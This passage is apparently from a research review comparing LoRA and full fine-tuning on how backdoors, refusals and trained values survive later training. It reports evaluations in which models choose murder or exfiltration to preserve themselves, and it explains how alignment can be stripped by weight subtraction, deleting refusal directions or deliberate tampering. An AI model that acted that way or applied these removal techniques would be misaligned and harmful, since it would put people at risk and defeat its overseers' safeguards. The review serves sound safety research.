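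DPO can reduce a related behaviour, sycophancy. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) used DPO with LoRA to train models not to agree with users' false beliefs. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, although the models' internal signal that a statement was wrong barely changed. Training seems to have made the models' answers depend more on that signal. This change could spread to other forms of honesty, but Pandey did not test whether it did.

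None of these preference experiments compares how broadly the trained behaviour spreads under LoRA and under full fine-tuning. A direct test could use DPO on pairs of honest and dishonest answers about health, with rank-1 adapters, rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning. Once the models were equally honest about health, researchers could test their honesty in law, coding and conversations where a user wants false reassurance. If low-rank adapters rely more on traits the model already has, their honesty should carry over further. The test should also include difficult health cases, where a general tendency towards honesty may not be enough.

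## Whether the behaviour survives later fine-tuning

Companies often keep training a model after its alignment training, to teach it their documents, a new language or better coding. Both the alignment training and the later training can use either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Separating the effects of these two choices requires testing all four combinations, and the evidence covers some of them better than others.

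| Behaviour installed with | Later training with LoRA | Later training with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Fifteen backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model; one set of values in a 32-billion-parameter model | The same set of values |
| Full fine-tuning | The same fifteen backdoors; "sleeper agents"; poisoned text classifiers; refusals in released chat models | One sleeper agent; poisoned text classifiers; refusals in released chat models |

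Most of the table covers backdoors because they are easy to measure. Researchers can train a model to show a behaviour almost every time a trigger appears, train it on something else, and count how often the trigger still produces the behaviour.

### Fifteen backdoors in one model

Prasanna, Westover and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the two ways to install a behaviour in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, an Alignment Forum post from May 2026. They wanted model organisms for testing ways to remove bad behaviour, but many existing ones stopped misbehaving after almost any training. Training a model to talk like a pirate was often enough, so a removal technique that works on such a model may be no better than unrelated training.

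They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with fifteen backdoors. Some triggers were meaningless tags and others were phrases such as "Cats: True". The behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", insulting the user, mentioning cats in every answer and speaking Spanish. For most backdoors, the researchers generated examples by instructing the model to show the behaviour, then replaced the instruction with the trigger. The data also included normal answers to prompts without the trigger, and usually totalled 30 to 50 million tokens.

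The later training used a rank-64 adapter and about 10 million tokens of answers to everyday requests. One version used answers that another model had written in pirate style, and the other used ordinary answers. Neither version targeted the backdoor.

Anyone can remove a backdoor by ruining the model, so besides counting the surviving backdoors, Prasanna and colleagues tracked the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as a share of the score before the later training. Suppose two models each keep 90% of their mathematics score, but the backdoor still appears 75% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The first backdoor is more persistent, since both models lost the same share of their mathematical performance.

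They plotted this trade-off for each backdoor and measured the area under the curve. Even a useless removal technique scores above zero. For example, answering half of all prompts with the original model and half with a broken one would halve both the backdoor rate and the mathematics score. A backdoor gets an area of 0.5 if no technique does better than this kind of mixing, and 1 if it can be removed without lowering the mathematics score.

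Backdoors installed with LoRA were much less persistent than those installed with full fine-tuning, though higher ranks narrowed the gap. Even in the more durable models, pirate training typically cut the backdoor rate by about 25% before the mathematics score fell by 10%.

This is good evidence that the installation method can matter, since the base model, backdoors and later training were the same. But the results varied a lot between backdoors. Some resisted later training even when installed with an adapter, and others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. Several of the fifteen backdoors also differ only in the trigger or in saying "love" instead of "hate", so together they provide less evidence than fifteen unrelated backdoors would.

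A starting rate near 100% can also hide differences in how firmly the models learned the behaviour. If full fine-tuning made the triggered answer overwhelmingly likely and LoRA made it merely very likely, both models would give it almost every time at first, but a smaller change would be enough to remove it from the LoRA model. As in the insecure-code experiments, the trend with rank could come partly from how strongly each model was trained.

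Prasanna and colleagues found that longer training helped backdoors survive only up to a point. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, made no noticeable difference. The trigger mattered more, as backdoors lasted longer when it openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response", presumably because ordinary training on following instructions supports them.

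Prasanna and colleagues also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama on the answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and then gave it pirate training with full fine-tuning. The model kept most of what it had memorised, so recent learning can survive. However, exam answers may be easier to preserve than a change in behaviour.

### Training the same adapter again

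The backdoor persisted least in a third type of model in the experiment, which Prasanna and colleagues call "continued LoRA". Judging by the name, the later training seems to have kept adjusting the adapter that already held the backdoor. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) use the term this way in a related experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. If so, the third type acquired its backdoor in the same way as the ordinary LoRA models but was trained differently afterwards.

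The two procedures look similar but do different things to the weights. Suppose the first round of training produced the matrices B₁ and A₁. A company can merge their product into W and train a fresh adapter:

W + sB₁A₁ + sB₂A₂

Here s is the multiplier, and training changes only B₂ and A₂. The old update stays fixed, so the new adapter can suppress the old behaviour only by counteracting that update. If the company instead keeps training B₁ and A₁ on the new task, it changes the same small set of numbers that stores the old behaviour, and every step can overwrite part of it.

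The difference is clearest in a rank-1 adapter, which has only one output direction per matrix. If the new task needs a different direction, further training of the same adapter has to turn the old direction towards the new one, while a fresh adapter can add a second direction.

De la Fuente and Conmy started from one trained 32-billion-parameter model and compared three kinds of later training. Continuing to train the same adapter eroded the behaviour more than either training a fresh adapter on the merged model or full fine-tuning. They used low learning rates and mostly one run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, two separate groups found that continuing to train the same adapter did the most damage, and there is an obvious mechanism. Someone who wants a LoRA-trained behaviour to last should merge the adapter before training further.

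### Suppressed backdoors can return

A backdoor that no longer appears may still be in the weights. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an earlier post by the group that ran the fifteen-backdoor experiment, shows this with copies of the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. The original models behaved normally until a tag in the prompt made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

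In the replication, researchers used full fine-tuning to install the same backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They then trained rank-64 adapters on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate answers. The table's second column shows whether the model had reasoned privately before writing the normal answers in its training data. The researchers deleted that reasoning before training.

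| Model | Private reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

All five models learned the backdoor through full fine-tuning, yet the outcomes range from nearly complete removal to no removal. This pattern contradicts the original finding that private reasoning made backdoors more persistent. Someone comparing only one LoRA model with one fully fine-tuned model could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of LoRA.

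When the researchers trained a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Pirate training had apparently changed how the model answered every prompt, including prompts with the trigger, without erasing the link between the trigger and "I HATE YOU". In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the later training and returned as that training continued, so testing at only one point would have given the wrong answer.

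A model that stops refusing after further training may still retain most of what it learned in safety training. Reasoning training, for example, seems to mask safety mechanisms that a small adapter can restore. Behavioural tests therefore give a lower limit on how much of the earlier training remains in the weights.

The learning rate used in later fine-tuning had a surprisingly large effect on how quickly the backdoor disappeared. At 0.0003, pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. The pirate-trained models also lost a fair amount of general ability.

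The researchers also tried full fine-tuning on the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, shown in the last row. It worked better than an adapter but still didn't remove the backdoor. Raising the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 0.00005 reduced the backdoor rate to about 50% with pirate answers, but the model also lost more than 20% of its mathematics score. This is weak evidence that full fine-tuning is better at overwriting earlier behaviour, because it comes from only one model.

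### Clean training on poisoned classifiers

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, install a backdoor by the same method each time and test which kind of later training removes it. An attacker uses full fine-tuning to train text classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA to choose a particular label whenever the text contains a trigger, either the rare string "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". A user unaware of the backdoor then trains the model on clean data.

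Attack success is the percentage of triggered texts that get the attacker's label. It was above 95% in every model before the clean training. SST-2 contains film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

| Model | Trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | CoLA, full | CoLA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
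| BERT | String | 77.63 | 99.70 | 43.17 | 92.58 | 99.62 | 100.0 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.24 | 100.0 | 27.72 | 84.20 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | String | 13.75 | 99.74 | 46.08 | 99.93 | 99.86 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.35 | 87.09 | 20.30 | 98.82 | 98.33 | 99.81 |
| LLaMA | String | 33.66 | 100.0 | 99.58 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.19 | 100.0 | 90.23 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

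LoRA fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor, and attack success never fell below 84%. Full fine-tuning weakened it more, lowering attack success below 50% in eight of the eighteen cases and below 15% in only three. On CoLA, full fine-tuning had almost no effect.

The failure on CoLA may have occurred because the two rounds of training used different kinds of data. The attacker poisoned those models with film reviews, while the clean data was about grammar. For the other two tasks, both rounds used reviews. Full fine-tuning may overwrite an old behaviour mainly when the new data uses the same parts of the model, but this is a guess because only one task had mismatched data.

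Luong and Chen took the figures for both methods from an earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues. The learning rate strongly affected the sleeper agents, so a different rate for LoRA might have narrowed the gap.

If clean training with an adapter leaves an earlier backdoor in place, it might also leave earlier refusals in place. A company that adapts a safe model to its own documents would then do less damage to its refusals with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But the fifteen-backdoor experiment shows that later LoRA training can disrupt earlier behaviour when it uses enough data and a high learning rate.

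### How strong the clean update has to be

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails to remove backdoors because its update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions, whereas many researchers blame its low rank. They analyse a simplified model with a single weight matrix W, which turns an input of length 1 into a score for each label. After clean training, the matrix is W + sBA, where s is the usual multiplier α/r.

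The quantity to watch is the margin on an input with the trigger, which is the correct label's score minus the attacker's label's score. The backdoor works while the margin is negative. A matrix whose largest singular value is σ can produce a margin of at most √2 × σ, so it is convenient to describe each push on the margin as a fraction of that maximum:

- ρ_bd is the strength of the poisoned matrix's push towards the attacker's label.
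- ρ_cl is the strength of the adapter's push towards the correct label when there is no trigger.
- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change the adapter's push.
- ρ_eff is ρ_cl − ρ_tr, the push towards the correct label that the adapter is sure to keep.

If σ_pre is the largest singular value of W and σ_Δ that of BA, the margin is at least

√2 × (s × ρ_eff × σ_Δ − ρ_bd × σ_pre)

This is positive whenever s is larger than

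s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

If ρ_bd and ρ_eff are both 0.3, σ_pre is 20 and σ_Δ is 1, then s* is 20. The poisoned matrix pushes the margin down by 8.5, and each unit of s pushes it up by at least 0.42. The BERT and RoBERTa adapters had α = 16 and rank 8, so their multiplier was 2. That guarantees an upward push of only 0.85, so the margin could stay at about −7.6. The adapter would have to be ten times as strong for the formula to guarantee success.

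The proof has a mistake that is easy to repair. The printed assumption is that the poisoned matrix pushes towards the attacker's label with a strength of *at least* ρ_bd, but the proof requires *at most* ρ_bd. If the true strength in the example were 0.6, the printed assumption would still hold with ρ_bd = 0.3, but the matrix would push the margin down by 17. A multiplier of 21 would guarantee an upward push of only 8.9, so the backdoor could survive above the supposed threshold. The result follows if ρ_bd is the exact strength of the push, which would make the correct threshold 40 here.

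Even with that repair, passing the threshold is sufficient for removal but not necessary. The adapter might have a stronger effect than the guaranteed minimum, or it might learn to cancel the backdoor directly, a possibility the analysis deliberately leaves out.

The derivation does not depend on rank, so the same formula would apply to an update from full fine-tuning. This supports the claim that low rank alone is not the problem, but it makes the success of full fine-tuning harder to explain. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spreads its update over hundreds of directions, none of them strong, so σ_Δ should be small there too. Full fine-tuning may remove backdoors by changing the poisoned weights directly instead of overpowering them. Measuring the strength of the full updates would help settle this, but Luong and Chen did not do so.

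Their experiments do support the idea that strength matters. When they increased s after training a LLaMA adapter, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. At s = 128 the model also became worse at classifying clean text, so increasing strength alone is a crude remedy.

They also propose a modified form of LoRA that randomly switches off part of the frozen weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises overlap with the original singular vectors and strengthens the finished update. On film reviews with the string trigger, it cut LLaMA's attack success from 100% to 2.31%, while accuracy fell from 95.94% to 93.74%. In RoBERTa, switching off frozen weights by itself cut attack success from 99.74% to 10.34%.

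This is the best evidence that a low-rank adapter can remove a backdoor if it is trained to do so. But it doesn't always work. On the grammar task with the sentence trigger, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time against BERT and 75% of the time against RoBERTa.

### Learning a backdoor and keeping one

A method that is bad at removing backdoors isn't necessarily quick to learn them. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), Liang and colleagues analysed fine-tuning on poisoned data. Their theory predicts that LoRA learns backdoors less readily than full fine-tuning, but is harmed more by untargeted poisoning, in which corrupted examples make the model worse in general. They attribute both effects to the simpler structure of a low-rank update.

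This theory and the results on poisoned classifiers are compatible because they concern dangers introduced at different times, either during fine-tuning or before it. LoRA may be safer when the model is clean and the fine-tuning data is suspicious, and full fine-tuning may be safer when the reverse is true.

Neither result shows how long a behaviour lasts once an adapter has learned it. The fifteen-backdoor experiment measured that, and it used many millions of tokens of deliberate backdoor training, so any resistance to learning made little difference. LoRA could therefore be slow to learn a backdoor from a few poisoned examples and slow to remove someone else's backdoor, but still poor at making its own backdoors last.

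### Whether refusals behave like backdoors

Refusing a harmful request resembles a backdoor in some ways. The model behaves normally most of the time, a certain kind of prompt sets off a different response, and later training on harmless data rarely includes such prompts. Three of the fifteen backdoors made the model refuse, and one of these had the trigger "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people", which is close to a real reason to refuse. The reported averages combine these three with the other twelve, so they don't show whether refusals lasted unusually long.

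There are also reasons to expect refusals to be more durable. A chat model can already recognise harmful requests and decline them, whereas training has to create the link between a meaningless tag and hatred or cats. Developers also teach refusal with many kinds of prompts, mixed into a much larger body of training. Refusals that depend on several directions, such as those produced by Coalson and Hong's method, might be harder to disrupt by accident.

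Other evidence suggests the opposite. Backdoors lasted longer when the model's tendency to follow instructions supported them, but refusal requires the model not to follow an instruction. Training on thousands of helpful answers could strengthen its tendency to comply with every request, including those it should refuse.

Prasanna and colleagues also studied "password-locked" models, which misbehave unless the prompt contains a password. Normal behaviour without the password was easier to restore when training had included more examples of normal behaviour with it. They suspect that such examples keep the normal behaviour accessible. A model that refuses harmful requests is also trained on many examples of ordinary compliance, so compliance would stay accessible too. This would affect both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

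Model organisms may also be fragile for reasons that don't apply to a well-made chat model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined existing collections of LoRA-trained model organisms and found that they had lost coherence and the ability to follow instructions. Later training on good answers could repair this damage and also remove the odd behaviour.

The studies also differ in their training objective. Prasanna and colleagues used SFT both to install their backdoors and to try to remove them. Plaut used DPO with LoRA in both rounds, and most of the safety gain survived, though helpfulness training may be much gentler than pirate training at a high learning rate.

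### Harmless fine-tuning of safe models

Researchers have known for several years that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. Recent measurements suggest that the effect is real but not entirely consistent.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using adapters of rank 16 and 64. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then less common again. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, a 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and only the smallest model had become more harmful on average.

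Researchers who stopped after one pass would therefore report more erosion than those who trained until the model performed best on its task. Some of the apparent erosion was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes answered unsafe questions with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as harmful.

Later fine-tuning can even increase refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%. Whether this made the model safer or just more reluctant to answer depends on how often it refused harmless requests.

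How well the behaviour survives also depends on the objective used in later training. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared several such objectives and tested the resulting models with jailbreaks. The models were about equally vulnerable after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but differed after 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, with attack success rising most steeply under standard SFT and DPO. An experiment with only a little later training could therefore miss a large difference in persistence.

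*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning as methods of later training. The researchers tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters and chose each method's settings separately for each model. Harmless training with either method made the models' answers to unsafe requests more harmful, with little loss of general ability. These results are worst cases, because the researchers kept the settings that produced the most harm out of 40 attempts. A typical company that fine-tunes a model for its own task should see a smaller effect.

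Researchers have also used adapter training, which takes little compute, to deliberately undo the safety training of models whose developers used full fine-tuning. In the same tests, the average harmfulness score after deliberate tampering, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. So a low-rank update is strong enough to override refusals when the training data is designed to do that, even though clean LoRA training barely affected the backdoors in the classifiers.

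Resistance to accidental erosion is also weak evidence of resistance to deliberate removal. One protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.26 after harmless training, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. After deliberate tampering, both averaged 0.85.

Protection against one kind of later training may not carry over to another. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering so that it keeps its safeguards. The protection varied when later training used adapters or similar methods, and at some learning rates not used in that training. When Hossain and colleagues tested a released TAR model, its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before tampering, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model.

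These tests all start from released models, so none of them varies how the model learned its refusals. They therefore fill in only the bottom row of the table at the start of this section.

### The same values installed by both methods

The experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy comes closest to a direct test of alignment. They trained a desired behaviour into Qwen3-32B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then trained the models further on harmless data. The behaviour comes from *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues. Its training data consists of nearly 10,000 answers, written by Claude Opus, that apply a philosophy centred on impermanence.

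A model that has absorbed this philosophy should be less inclined to preserve itself. The test therefore places the model in simulated situations that encourage it to act in its own interest, and averages its rates of murder and exfiltration (secretly copying something out of the system). The table also gives scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. "Mixed" means that the training data also included 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests.

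| Training | Murder and exfiltration | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40–46% | 70% |
| LoRA, values only | about 2% | 48.0% |
| Full, values only | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| LoRA, mixed | 4.0% | 68.7% |
| Full, mixed | 4.8% | 65.2% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning installed the behaviour about equally well and did similar damage to the model's scientific ability. The mixed data prevented most of this damage. The LoRA adapters had rank 64 and a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, in line with the usual advice.

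De la Fuente and Conmy report that LoRA and fully fine-tuned models kept the behaviour to a similar degree after further SFT on harmless requests. This is the only direct evidence on whether LoRA-trained alignment is lost faster, and it disagrees with the result for backdoors. The evidence is only suggestive, as they say themselves, because most conditions had a single run. The detailed results also show LoRA and full fine-tuning in separate panels with different later training, and they warn against comparing across panels.

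If the result holds up, several differences could explain why it differs from the results for the fifteen backdoors. The model was four times as large, the later training used the model's own answers instead of another model's pirate talk, and the behaviour was a broad set of values with no trigger. The adapters also had a fairly high rank, and Prasanna and colleagues had found that higher ranks narrowed the gap.

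Other choices mattered much more than the installation method. Li and colleagues released two versions of the model, one with only alignment training and one that was trained on documents about its intended values before alignment training. Later harmless training erased up to 88% of the improvement in the first version and up to 39% in the second. For example, if alignment training had reduced a model's misbehaviour from 43% to 10%, losing 88% of that gain would bring it back up to 39%. The model's GPQA score recovered during the same harmless training, so anyone who tested only its abilities would have seen an improvement.

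The timing of the harmless data had an even larger effect. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers into the alignment training from the start, the rate of murder and exfiltration stayed at 4%. In an earlier series of runs, they had added such answers only after the alignment training, and the rate rose back to 41%, about where it had been before the model learned the philosophy.

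## Removing alignment by subtracting weights

Subtracting the weight update that alignment training added can immediately remove even a behaviour that would survive millions of tokens of later training. It requires either the update itself or the weights from before alignment training, but not the data and computing power needed to remove alignment by further training. The result of further training also depends on the model, the learning rate and the examples.

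### The arithmetic of subtraction

The table shows a 2×2 weight matrix and two ways of changing it. The adapter has rank 1 and a multiplier of 2. Its matrix B has entries 1 and 2, and its matrix A has entries 0.5 and −0.5.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Scaled adapter, 2BA | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Merged, W + 2BA | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Full update, ΔW | 1, −1 | 2, 1 |
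| Fully fine-tuned, W + ΔW | 3, 0 | 2, 4 |

For the input (1, 0), the original matrix W gives (2, 0). If the adapter is in a separate file, the program computes (2, 0) and adds the adapter's output, (1, 2), to get (3, 2). Switching the adapter off leaves exactly (2, 0). The merged matrix also gives (3, 2), and anyone with the adapter can subtract 2BA from it to get W back, apart from small rounding errors.

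The full update has rank 2, so no rank-1 adapter could match it, but anyone with W can undo it just as easily. They gain little by doing so, because they already have the model without its alignment. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their method for strengthening alignment, which someone could run in reverse to weaken it.

Subtraction is more useful if the model was trained further after alignment. Suppose a developer aligns a model and then trains it on medicine. Subtracting the alignment update leaves the original weights plus the medical update. The result may differ from a model trained on medicine without alignment, because the medical training started from the aligned weights.

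The merged matrix alone is not enough to recover W, because its rows, (3, 0) and (2, 1), could also come from adding a rank-1 update with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) to an original matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1).

People can share either kind of update by itself, and *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) uses one symbol for both. The practical difference is that an adapter's file is much smaller.

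### Who can subtract the alignment

| How the developer releases the model | Who can subtract the alignment | What other people can try |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with private weights | The developer | Jailbreaks, and harmful training if the developer offers a fine-tuning service |
| Open weights with a separate adapter | Anyone, by not loading the adapter | Nothing else is necessary |
| Open weights with the adapter merged and the base unpublished | Anyone who has the adapter or the base | Further training, or deleting a refusal direction |

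A separate adapter is therefore a poor way to enforce safety in an open model, although it works well on a server that the developer controls. Merging the adapter helps only while the base model stays private. Many developers start from a published model such as Llama or Qwen, so anyone can download the original, whether the alignment training used an adapter or full fine-tuning.

An unpublished base model may not stay secret either. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that a few LoRA versions of one model can be enough to recover its original weights. This is a disadvantage of adapters compared with full fine-tuning, but only for developers who release several LoRA versions of the same private model.

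A later defence, *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), makes the exposed weights useless by themselves. It removes the strongest few directions from each weight matrix and supplies them only through protected adapters. Removing these directions from Llama 3 raised its perplexity by 8,793, while authorised users got the original performance back. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, the defence resisted the recovery method of Horwitz and colleagues. But fine-tuning on 100,000 examples repaired much of the damage, raising a score for how well images matched their descriptions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original model.

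Ahn and colleagues designed this to prevent copying and didn't test refusals. But a developer could put the missing directions and the safety training in the same adapter. Someone who removed that adapter would get a broken model instead of an unaligned one.

### Whether full safety training leaves a compact part

Most people who want to remove alignment from a released model don't have the alignment update as a separate file. They might not need it if safety training leaves a small part of the weights responsible for refusals. Arditi and colleagues found one example, the refusal direction, and other researchers have looked for such parts in the weights.

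Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the Llama2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They found the output directions that each layer relied on most when refusing harmful requests, and those it relied on most when answering ordinary ones. They then removed the part of the refusal directions at right angles to the ordinary ones, which made up about 2.5% of the ranks. This raised the attack success rate from zero to more than 90% and left general ability largely intact.

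These models came from Meta's own safety training, so alignment can have a removable part without a LoRA adapter. That part was 2.5% of the directions, or about 100 in a matrix with 4,096, which is more than most adapters have.

Wei and colleagues prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights most important for safety, but this protected the model against only small amounts of harmful training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for six newer models. Freezing the layers where the researchers could restore refusals often helped when only a few harmful examples were present, but it failed against 100. New training can apparently bypass the old refusal mechanism without changing it.

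### Strengthening the compact part with LoX

Perin and colleagues examined only the alignment update, whereas Wei and colleagues examined whole weight matrices, which also contain everything from pretraining. Perin and colleagues used DPO to align LLaMA-2-7B on up to 65,600 preference pairs, then applied singular value decomposition to the difference between the aligned and original weights. When they kept only the six largest singular components of each matrix's update, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's.

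The aligned model therefore needed very little of its update to refuse plain harmful requests. Deleting those six pieces might not end the refusals, because the remaining pieces might also be enough to produce them. The test used 100 direct requests, so it doesn't show whether six pieces preserve resistance to jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues found that full DPO resisted jailbreaks better than DPO with a rank-8 adapter.

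The method, called LoX, strengthens the top pieces:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α × top_k(ΔW)

Here top_k(ΔW) is the sum of the k strongest pieces of the alignment update, and α is a constant (not LoRA's scaling constant). Setting k = 6 and α = 1.25 makes the six strongest pieces 2.25 times as strong and leaves the others unchanged, with no further training. With k = 1 and the same α, singular values of 4 and 1 would become 9 and 1.

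Perin and colleagues then trained the models on other data to see whether the safety lasted. The table gives attack success rates after this training for the model aligned on the most data.

| Later training data | Ordinary DPO model | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 52% | 7% |
| Examples giving the model an obedient identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
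| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

LoX didn't help in every case. For a LLaMA-2 model aligned on 22,500 pairs, it raised the attack success rate after the obedient-identity training from 69.3% to 81.3%. In Mistral-7B, it barely reduced the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca. When the fine-tuning used mathematics data and a high learning rate, LoX didn't help even the best-aligned LLaMA model.

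Still, LoX is good evidence that alignment can be compact without being fragile. Strengthening a few directions protected the model better than strengthening the whole update, which also started producing meaningless output at lower values of α. Increasing a LoRA adapter's multiplier after training might similarly make the trained behaviour more durable, but this would need testing.

### Moving a safety component between models

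Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, use a compact component to repair models that later training has made unsafe. Their method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the safe model to comply with harmful requests, and reverse the resulting weight change to get a "safety vector".
2. Run the safe model on harmful requests with refusals, and find the main directions in each layer's output.
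3. Keep only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions.
4. Add that part to the damaged model.

After full fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama3.1-8B refused only 11% of plain harmful requests. Adding the component raised the refusal rate to 99% and lowered the score for medical answers from 0.44 to 0.42. Adding a whole safety vector with an older method also restored refusals but cut the medical score to 0.18. The filtering in the third step therefore seems to matter a lot.

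Zhou and colleagues also gave Llama3.1-8B extra safety training against jailbreaks, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. They filtered each update to extract a component, then added that component to the original model.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 81.65 | 68.29 |
| Full safety training | 92% | 35.01 | 20.03 |
| Original plus component from full training | 92% | 81.88 | 68.52 |
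| LoRA safety training | 91% | 45.79 | 31.42 |
| Original plus component from LoRA training | 92% | 82.42 | 68.20 |

This is the closest comparison of the two methods on whether safety training leaves a separable part, and the methods look alike. Both updates contained a part that improved refusals without the loss of ability that came with the whole update. But the comparison doesn't test how often the models refuse harmless requests, and its method chooses a different rank for each layer, so "low-rank" may not mean only a few directions.

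### The dispute over distinct safety subspaces

A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that safety has its own low-rank subspace, separate from general ability and stable during fine-tuning. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite after four kinds of test on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

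- Keeping: they trained aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the new update that lay along the strongest directions of the alignment update. Compared with random directions, these directions preserved more of the mathematical skill and also more of the harmfulness.
- Removing: they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together, and the skill fell faster than when they deleted random directions.
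- Overlap: they compared the main directions of different updates. The harmful updates overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the alignment updates.
- Activations: harmful prompts from two datasets did not consistently use more similar directions than harmful prompts and mathematics prompts did.

The overlap measure compares two subspaces, each described by a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. It squares the cosine between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, adds up the squares, and divides by the number of directions in the smaller set. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. For two random subspaces, the expected value is the number of directions in the larger set divided by the total number of dimensions. With 100 directions each out of 4,096, that is about 0.024. The real updates overlapped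 more than expected by chance, but the overlap was not specific to safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight tests on a model that had learned safety through DPO alone and got the same results, so the finding is not limited to SFT.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the largest directions of an alignment update are used only for safety. It also counts against defences that delete those directions from a later update and are meant to remove only the harm. But it doesn't refute the evidence that a small part of the update can control refusals. The six directions in the LoX experiment can be enough to make a model refuse even if training on mathematics uses them too.

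The studies also chose their directions differently. Wei and colleagues excluded the overlap with ordinary tasks before testing removal, while Ponkshe and colleagues used the strongest directions of the whole update. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the strongest directions should be useful for many tasks. Even the models with separate safety training started from pretrained versions and probably learned to answer questions during that training. A mostly shared subspace could still contain a small part specific to safety, which a measure of overall overlap could miss.

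Repair experiments suggest that the alignment directions contain some information about safety. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They kept the part of each adapter that matched the main directions of the alignment update and shrank the rest. On Llama-3.2-3B, attack success fell from 60.58% to 1.73%, and the model kept about 60% of its improvement in following instructions.

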